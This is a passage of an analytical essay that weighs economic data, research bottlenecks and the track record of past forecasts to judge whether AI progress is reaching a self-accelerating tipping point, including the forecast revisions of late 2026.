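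Thorstad's second reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. Donoho made a similar point about language models. The METR study weakens this objection somewhat, because Anthropic's scores rose faster without training compute growing any faster, so more of the gain must have come from using computing power better. But the scale of a benchmark index is a matter of convention, so it can't establish what would count as a linear gain in intelligence.

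### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's third reason is that speeding up part of a process leaves the rest as a bottleneck. If AI makes 80% of research work instantaneous and the other 20% takes as long as before, research becomes five times as fast, and better AI can't speed it up further. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, research becomes 5.3 times as fast. In either case, each further improvement in AI adds less to research, so λ falls towards zero.

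Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. A better programmer can prepare a training run in less time but can't make the chips run it faster. Cotra's formula treats labour and computing power as partly interchangeable, so ten times as much labour always raises the rate of discovery about threefold. If researchers need the two in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour stops helping once all the chips are busy.

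One answer is that the slow part of the work could shrink. AI may take over some of the remaining 20%, or find ways to learn as much from smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Companies also keep buying chips, so computing power for experiments can grow even if its growth doesn't accelerate. A tipping point also requires less than the growth Thorstad disputes. Even if φ + λ stayed above 1 for only a few doublings before a bottleneck, AI could advance much further in those years than it would have on the earlier trend.

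METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress within 12 months. That weakens the objection that experiments already make a doubling impossible. But METR is not confident in its assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Twelve months is also a short period for testing Thorstad's claim. At twice the old pace, it would bring two years' worth of ordinary progress, and a later bottleneck could still stop growth from accelerating.

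## Whether economic data show a break

Faster AI research would matter to most people only if it changed what the economy produces. Technical measures such as link speed have grown exponentially for decades, but economic output does not necessarily change to match.

### Claasen's law

In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness grows only with the logarithm of technical performance:

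usefulness = log(technology)

By this rule, upgrading a connection from 10 to 100 megabits per second brings as much benefit as upgrading it from 100 to 1,000, although the second step adds ten times as much speed. Under Nielsen's law, speed grows 50% a year, so each tenfold step takes 5.7 years and the benefit grows linearly while speed grows exponentially.

The law may even overstate the benefit of faster connections. Downloading a one-gigabyte film takes 800 seconds at 10 megabits per second, 80 seconds at 100 and 8 seconds at 1,000, so the first upgrade saves 12 minutes but the second saves only 72 seconds.

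Claasen's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for thresholds. A video call that is unusable at 0.1 megabits per second works well at 5, so that increase is worth far more than the logarithm implies. The law also describes the benefit to one user and leaves out what everyone gains when more people connect. Still, it explains how a technology can improve exponentially for decades without output doing the same.

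### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, worked out what economic statistics should look like if information technology were about to cause runaway growth. He first circulated the paper in 2015.

His central question was how easily businesses can replace workers with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a standard model,

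capital income / labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

"Effective" capital counts better machines as more machines. If σ is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more plentiful. If σ is below 1, its share falls, because the scarce workers become more valuable.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and σ is 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. Doubling effective capital per worker then raises the ratio of capital income to labour income by 15%. If capital's share of income started at 40%, it would rise to 43%. With a σ of 0.8, the same doubling would reduce capital's share from 40% to 36%.

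Once capital earns nearly all income, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. Businesses reinvest part of their output in more capital, which produces more output. Because each unit of capital also improves every year, the growth rate keeps rising even though the rate of innovation is constant. In the limit, growth is double exponential, as in Kurzweil's formula.

Nordhaus looked for a rising share of information capital, such as computers and software, because a fast-growing input adds little to total growth if its share is small. For example, information capital that earns 5% of all income and grows by 20% a year adds one percentage point to economic growth. If computers get cheaper faster than businesses buy more of them, that share might fall to 2.5%, and the same 20% growth would add only half a point.

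*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the six tests in the published version:

| Measure | What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Acceleration | Slowdown |
| Wage growth | Acceleration | Slowdown |
| Price of capital goods | Very rapid decline | Slow decline outside computing |
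| Capital relative to output | Increase | Slight decrease |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Slow rise |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Slow rise |

Only the last two tests passed, and at the measured pace, each share would take roughly another century to approach 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

Some of the failed tests are stronger evidence than others. Falling productivity growth is direct evidence against an acceleration. The ratio of capital to output is weaker evidence, because very capable machines would each produce more, which could lower the ratio.

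A high σ may not be necessary either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data and data make capital more productive. Data and capital each produce only limited growth alone, but together they can drive output to infinity in a finite time, even if labour and capital complement each other at any given moment. Although this result comes from a model, it means a low measured σ can't rule out a later singularity.

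### An update to July 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the tests on its own list of Nordhaus's indicators, adds others, and updates the results monthly. In July 2026 it rated its 12 indicators as follows:

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
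| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's contribution along supply chains; energy use |

The lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. As in Nordhaus's study, the composition of capital and income is moving in the predicted direction, but growth is not.

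Even the "strong" ratings don't indicate a break. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates the indicator staying at its 2010 level with its usual fluctuations. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild. An indicator can therefore be rated strong for continuing an old trend at the old pace, which is how the lab describes both of its strong indicators.

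### Gordon's argument and two replies

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great acceleration is already over. Between 1920 and 1970, output per hour worked in the United States grew by 2.8% a year, but from 1970 to 2014 it grew by only 1.6%. Gordon attributes the earlier pace to electricity, running water, the car, and other inventions that changed nearly every part of life. Many of these changes, such as replacing a city's horses with motor vehicles or bringing clean water into every home, could happen only once.

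In his account, computers and the internet transformed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and office work. They raised productivity growth from the mid-1990s, but the revival faded after about 2004. Over the same decades, data transfer rates and computing power rose by factors of thousands or more. Kurzweil acknowledged the problem in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he calls the slowdown in measured productivity growth since the internet revolution one of the past decade's great economic mysteries.

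One reply is that output lags behind technology. American power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. At first, factories replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, describes such delays as a J-curve. Businesses first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which official statistics mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the investment starts to increase output. A lag could explain away any disappointing figure, so the argument can be tested only once someone says the lag is over. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity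 liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson did so in February 2026, saying the economy was entering the "harvest phase".

The other reply is that statisticians miss much of what digital technology produces, such as free search and maps. They do miss some of it, but they also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and indoor plumbing, so this can explain a slowdown only if the mismeasurement has grown worse. The economist Chad Syverson estimated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year, far more than published estimates of the internet's uncounted benefits.

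### American productivity in 2026

If the harvest phase has begun, official productivity figures should be rising by now. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures showing that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, while hours worked hardly changed. The table compares the longer trend with Gordon's figures. His figures cover the whole economy, while the BLS series excludes farms and government.

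| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% | 43 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |

Productivity growth has sped up since 2019, but only from an unusually low rate to about the long-run average. That period began three years before chatbots became popular, so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

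The 3.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the change over the full year. Growth was 2.1% in the second quarter, so the two quarters before that must have averaged about 1.4%. The same thing happened a year earlier. According to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 1.9% over the year. Revisions can also be large. The bureau first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, then raised it to 2.1%.

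Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* also cautions against relying on single quarters, but describes a pattern of generally firm growth since late 2022. That pattern is consistent with a modest contribution from AI, but also with other explanations. The Stanford lab run by the economist who announced the harvest phase found no break in productivity growth in July.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's theory predicts such a fall, but the share had been declining long before language models.

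### Activity and finished output

Some measures of AI-assisted work have risen much faster than productivity. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) declares that the singularity has begun and says that the company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years. Code is an input to a product, however, so producing more of it doesn't necessarily increase the value of the product by the same proportion.

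Extra code adds to economic output only if companies turn it into finished products and people use them. Some of it may never reach users, for instance if review and testing can't keep pace or customers have little need for more software.

Ma also cites Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who inferred that AI was making a large contribution to productivity because output in American information and communication industries rose in late 2025 while employment fell. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

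Building data centres for AI also adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, whether or not they later prove useful. The Nightly cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Growth from this construction can therefore be mistaken for growth from using AI.

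### The $44 trillion scenario

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which American GDP reaches $44.4 trillion by 2030 at 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. Growth in that scenario reaches 15% a year, a rate that would double the economy in about five years.

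Korinek and colleagues calculated this outcome from values they chose for AI's abilities and use in 2030. They did not measure or forecast it, and they did not say how likely any scenario is. The main assumptions are below, with GDP figures from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
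| Share of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on a task done with AI | 1.3–1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two. The extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to rise about 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. In the modest scenario, it doubles about every 28 months. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people. Under those conditions, nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs would be unemployed.

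Several omissions could make the result too high. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates what the economy could supply, but not whether people who have lost their incomes could buy it. The model also leaves out financial crises and political responses. Other features could make the result too low. The model excludes advances in robotics, and in it AI speeds up research only slightly because physical work remains a bottleneck. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case understated effects that were already visible.

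Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and its adoption both follow logistic curves, with all office-type work as the ceiling. The scenario's 15% growth comes from a rapid climb up those curves, and its equations can't produce the runaway growth of a singularity.

### Why a tipping point would show up late

Output per hour in the United States is growing by about 2% a year, so AI can't yet have caused anything like 15% growth across the American economy. A few companies could still have passed a threshold in their own research without it showing in these figures, because they are a small part of the economy.

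An example shows how long the delay could be. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of a country's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. Annual growth in total output over the next seven years would be 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7, 3.4, 4.8 and 7.3%. Ordinary fluctuations would hide the change for the first four years. By the end of the seventh, AI would produce a tenth of all output. Total growth accelerates even though AI's doubling time never changes, so an economic acceleration would not by itself prove that AI was speeding up its own development.

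The same delay makes it hard to tell the Anthropic scenarios apart. They diverge almost entirely after 2027, and Korinek and colleagues say that today's muted effects on jobs could fit either a modest outcome or the start of an extreme one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

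Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, expects a break to take longer to appear. He argues that electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive. If AI made new capital 1% more productive each year, economic growth would nearly double, but this would take about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. American data from the past 75 years show no such upward curve.

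Interest rates and investment can move sooner because they depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so it takes higher interest rates to persuade them. The Stanford lab finds that real rates are somewhat elevated, but investment has risen much more. The largest American technology companies spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $380 billion in 2025, and they are forecast to spend roughly twice the 2025 amount in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the companies expect a boom that raises productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold, and warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match.

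## What forecasters predicted and what happened

Technology companies building data centres for AI are betting on years of rapid growth. Telecom companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when many people believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Traffic kept growing, but far more slowly, and several of those companies went bankrupt. Forecasts whose dates have passed are a direct test of premise 3 of the tipping-point argument, that growth of this kind will continue.

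### Internet traffic doubling every 100 days

In an April 1998 white paper, the US Department of Commerce cited UUNET's estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. UUNET, part of the telecom company WorldCom, ran one of the internet's largest long-distance networks, or backbones. In *off-topic*, a thread on a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the department's figure to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist.

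Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician, and Kerry Coffman, both then at AT&T Labs, gathered what traffic figures they could and reported in 1998 that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Most providers kept their figures private, so by "doubling" they meant anything from 70% to 150% growth. The table compares their estimates for US backbones with two extrapolations from 1996, all in terabytes a month.

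| December | Estimated traffic | Growing twofold a year | Growing 12.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 230,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 2.9 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

After four years, the 100-day rule gives a figure at least a thousand times too high.

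The rule had been roughly true for a short time. Traffic rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling every three to four months. It had doubled about once a year before that burst, and it returned to that rate in 1997. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* (2001) shows how easily anyone could have seen that the burst had ended. If traffic had doubled every three months from 1994 to 2000, each of 500 million users would have accounted for 1.5 megabits per second around the clock, but most of them had modems that could carry at most 28 kilobits per second.

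People who repeated the claim also confused one company's network with the whole internet. According to Odlyzko, O'Dell and the UUNET executive John Sidgmore were mostly talking about the capacity of UUNET's network. In the same thread, Yu (2010) remembered a statement about UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume that the company had deliberately misled the public. Capacity is poor evidence of demand because a company can increase it just by building. The burst of traffic growth in 1995 and 1996 had left networks short of equipment. They caught up by building in 1997 and 1998, which made the claim look plausible just after traffic growth had slowed.

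According to Odlyzko's summary of the replies he received, many veterans at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that internet traffic was not growing tenfold a year, but they did not say so in public. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and the claim also helped engineers win budgets. Newcomers at small providers tended to believe it because their own traffic had sometimes grown that fast. Managers at AT&T's internet service repeated the claim to customers until Odlyzko talked them out of it at the end of 2000. Because AT&T's own traffic was growing only fourfold a year, they had thought the company was losing market share when it was gaining it.

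In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic doubling every three or four months proved that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand. But Odlyzko's figures for one transatlantic link show that traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, while capacity grew by 165%. He thought the claim about traffic doubling had helped to inflate telecom share prices, and later connected it with unused fibre and bankruptcies. The claim was only one of several causes. WorldCom, which collapsed in 2002, had also committed accounting fraud.

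Companies that built for a thousandfold increase in traffic were right that it would come. If traffic had grown 12.5-fold a year, the increase would have taken less than three years. At twofold a year it takes ten, and few companies could pay interest for that long on the debt for unused cables.

### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's price curve

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that window is still open. He also wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create it within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without any system that most researchers would call superhuman across the board. A levelling-off in hardware in the early 2000s would have counted against him, but it did not happen. His forecast has survived so far, but a 25-year window is not a demanding test, because until 2030 the absence of superhuman intelligence is also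 consistent with a forecast that nothing will happen for another century.

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check. By his formula, $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares this with the data in Kurzweil's own 2024 book and finds that the best machine of 2023 fell short by a factor of about 100.

That puts the real figure near 10¹⁴, which the formula had reached by about 2017, so computing was six or seven years behind the prediction. Counting from the formula's value for 2000, computing per dollar doubled about every 18 months, without the acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts. By the formula, the doubling time should have shrunk to 11 months by 2023. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 18 months, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2045. Kurzweil expected 10²⁶ by then, tens of millions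 of times more.

Hardware fell behind Kurzweil's curve, but AI advanced anyway, largely because companies spent billions on training instead of thousands. His date of 2029 for human-level AI may therefore turn out about right, which would be a good result for him as a forecaster but weak evidence for the formula.

His wider record shows the same overoptimism about timing. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that LessWrong volunteers reviewed 172 predictions he made in 1999 for the next ten years and judged 42% true and 46% false. They later judged 24% of his 105 predictions for 2019 true and 67% false. Many of the predictions that had not come true by 2009 had done so by 2020.

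### How forecasts of AI have scored

Some forecasters were much too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. FRI later reported that superforecasters had given a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance.

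A simple extrapolation also underestimated progress. In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, that trend gives 3.3 hours for a model released a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by as much, the model's horizon on the old tasks would have been about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast.

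METR's long record gave too slow a growth rate, and the most recent year or two would have given a better one. But someone forecasting internet traffic in 1997 would have done better to ignore the latest two years and use the longer record. Forecasters could not tell from past data alone which approach would work.

By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. By July, with more data, Lifland and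 Kokotajlo put the pace at around 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, and the averages depend on the method. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. Naam is much harsher. He finds that the tasks the scenario predicted AI would handle by late 2026 are more than 100 times as long as those it handles reliably inside AI companies. However, the scenario used METR-style test tasks, and he acknowledges that it had warned of a gap between tests and real work.

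| Forecast | Data behind it | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic grows 12.5-fold a year | UUNET's growth in the mid-1990s | Yearly from 1997 | About twofold: too high |
| Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge) | Hardware trends | 2030 | Open |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second (Kurzweil) | Twentieth-century computers | 2023 | About 10¹⁴: too high |
| AI wins Olympiad gold in 2035 (superforecasters) | Judgement | 2035 | 2025: too cautious |
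| Time horizons double every seven months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 hours by February 2026 | 12 hours: too cautious |
| AI 2027's predictions for 2025 | Benchmark trends and judgement | End of 2025 | About 65% of predicted pace: too high |

The extrapolations in the table mostly predicted the direction of change correctly but not the growth rate. Traffic growth slowed, time horizons began growing faster, and growth in computing per dollar did not accelerate as Kurzweil expected. This is a serious weakness in the tipping-point argument, because its supporters have to predict changes in the growth rate.

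### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was METR's newer data, which led him to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this second change brings the date forward by about six months, though it wasn't based on any new measurement.

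By August the group had lost some confidence in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work, though their forecast dates moved only slightly.

The large shift in forecasts followed METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the company's pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. On 10 November they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would rather lose all its human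 researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median had previously been around the end of 2028 and Lifland's around 2030. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
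| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Three of them depend on Anthropic's staff reports or its figures on automation, and the full model uses METR's estimate to choose which runs to keep. The full model gives a later date if the runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

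The group's August model had given the November speed-up less than a 4% chance, or odds of more than 24 to 1 against, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. To make the speed-up as likely as not, new evidence would have to be more than 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. It is hard to give METR's study that much weight, given its wide range and heavy redactions. But a surprise this large can also mean that the model was wrong, and the group mostly interpreted it that way. They had not worked out which part of the model had failed when they published the new dates.

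Mowshowitz thought careful forecasters should have revised their dates earlier, because METR's study confirmed what Anthropic had been saying for six weeks. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, while Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The criticism of the forecasters' timing is fair. It also means that their revision relied on a company's description of its own progress, a source they had previously discounted.

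Other evidence suggested a smaller change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of improvement on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI also published richer data than Anthropic. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They left open how much of the acceleration came from AI.

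### Christiano, Erdil and the surveys

Christiano, who years earlier had called it an open question whether growth rates could still rise to 100% a year, also became much more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

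His main reason was progress in mathematics, where he argued that AI had produced more advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He accepted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are also working much harder to automate it.

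This argument is useful because it does not depend on extending METR's curve, but it relies on an analogy that is weakest on the most important point, how quickly results can be checked. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but finding out whether a new training method works may take weeks on thousands of chips. In lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports a particular probability of takeover, and that any number is a subjective opinion.

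Other specialists are less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, co-author of the study of data movement in AI training, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their median dates were much further apart, with Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil putting full automation at 2040.

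Broader groups also gave later dates, at least before METR's study came out. In April and May 2026, FRI asked a panel of experts when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, chose 2050 as the most likely midpoint. Superforecasters chose 2047. FRI's definition required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July, the median forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

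The forecasts from FRI's experts and Metaculus differ by about two decades, partly because they use different definitions and partly because different people answer. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But underestimating benchmark progress does not show that these experts' dates for AI doing entire jobs are too late, because benchmark scores have often risen faster than practical use.

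### Declarations that the singularity has begun

A few industry leaders have gone further and announced that the singularity is already here. In January 2026, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote on social media that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to a technology founder who had completed more programming projects over the Christmas holiday than in the previous ten years. The founder's experience is evidence of how useful coding tools had become to one skilled person, but it doesn't measure a rate of growth. Altman made the same announcement in July, describing a smooth exponential with no identifiable tipping point.

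Clark made the most developed case, in a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up. His examples included AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, drug candidates in trials, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He argued that all of them rely on the same underlying technology, so progress should spread from field to field. He expected AI to reverse a half-century decline in research productivity.

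Clark's examples support the claim that AI now contributes to research, but his definition also requires science as a whole to have sped up. To show that, he would need to compare a rate before and after AI, such as the number of new drugs approved each year or the cost of finding one. Drugs now in trials can't yet appear in such figures. At several points he described the acceleration as something to expect "in the coming years", which makes the lecture closer to a forecast than to a report of something that has happened.

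All three men have money at stake. Altman runs OpenAI, Musk owns a competitor, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which, as Newsroom America notes, had recently sold shares to the public. Investors pay more for a company they believe is about to transform the world. These men also see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know things that outsiders don't. Clark acknowledged being both a narrator of events and one of the people behind them. He may be right despite his motives, but outsiders can give little weight to evidence they can't see.

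Sceptics usually reply that every exponential eventually flattens. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* makes this case and lists possible limits, including power, water, a financial crisis and public disillusionment. It compares AI with Moore's law, which was limited by the difficulty of removing heat from ever smaller transistors. The general point is correct, but it doesn't establish when AI progress will slow. Moore's law held for about half a century before it slowed, long enough to transform the economy. Christiano agrees that the present pace can't continue indefinitely, but thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. A sceptic would have to identify a limit that takes effect by 2027 to refute a forecast for that year.

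### How much agreement among forecasters adds

A reader who sees a dozen forecasts for 2027 may take them for a dozen pieces of evidence. Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), they contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with unrelated errors count as ten. If the correlation is 0.8, ten forecasts count as 1.2, and a thousand count as only 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation among forecasts of AI, but there are good reasons to think that it is high.

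Many forecasts begin with METR's chart, which Kokotajlo and colleagues still rated above any other piece of evidence in April. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the benchmark was how many people first encountered the idea that AI will be a big deal. Even figures that look new can depend on it. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the longest tasks AI can complete at 30 to 40 hours. Todd estimated this by converting scores from Anthropic's own index into time horizons. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, or Anthropic's index overstates the abilities of its recent models, his figure is wrong too.

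Many of the forecasters also know one another. Mother Jones points out that Christiano and Cotra, two of the most prominent voices in November, are married. METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that one co-author of its study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. People who talk regularly tend to notice the same evidence and make the same mistakes, though this does not make their forecasts wrong. In the 1990s, the network engineers who knew that traffic was doubling only once a year were also a close group, and outsiders learned from them too late.

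Forecasts from people who disagree can therefore be more useful, particularly if they predict something that people can soon observe. Erdil gave Patel a median of 2040 for full automation. For 2027, he predicted AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that could control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in the same year. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to check at least one of these forecasts without access to an AI company's internal data.
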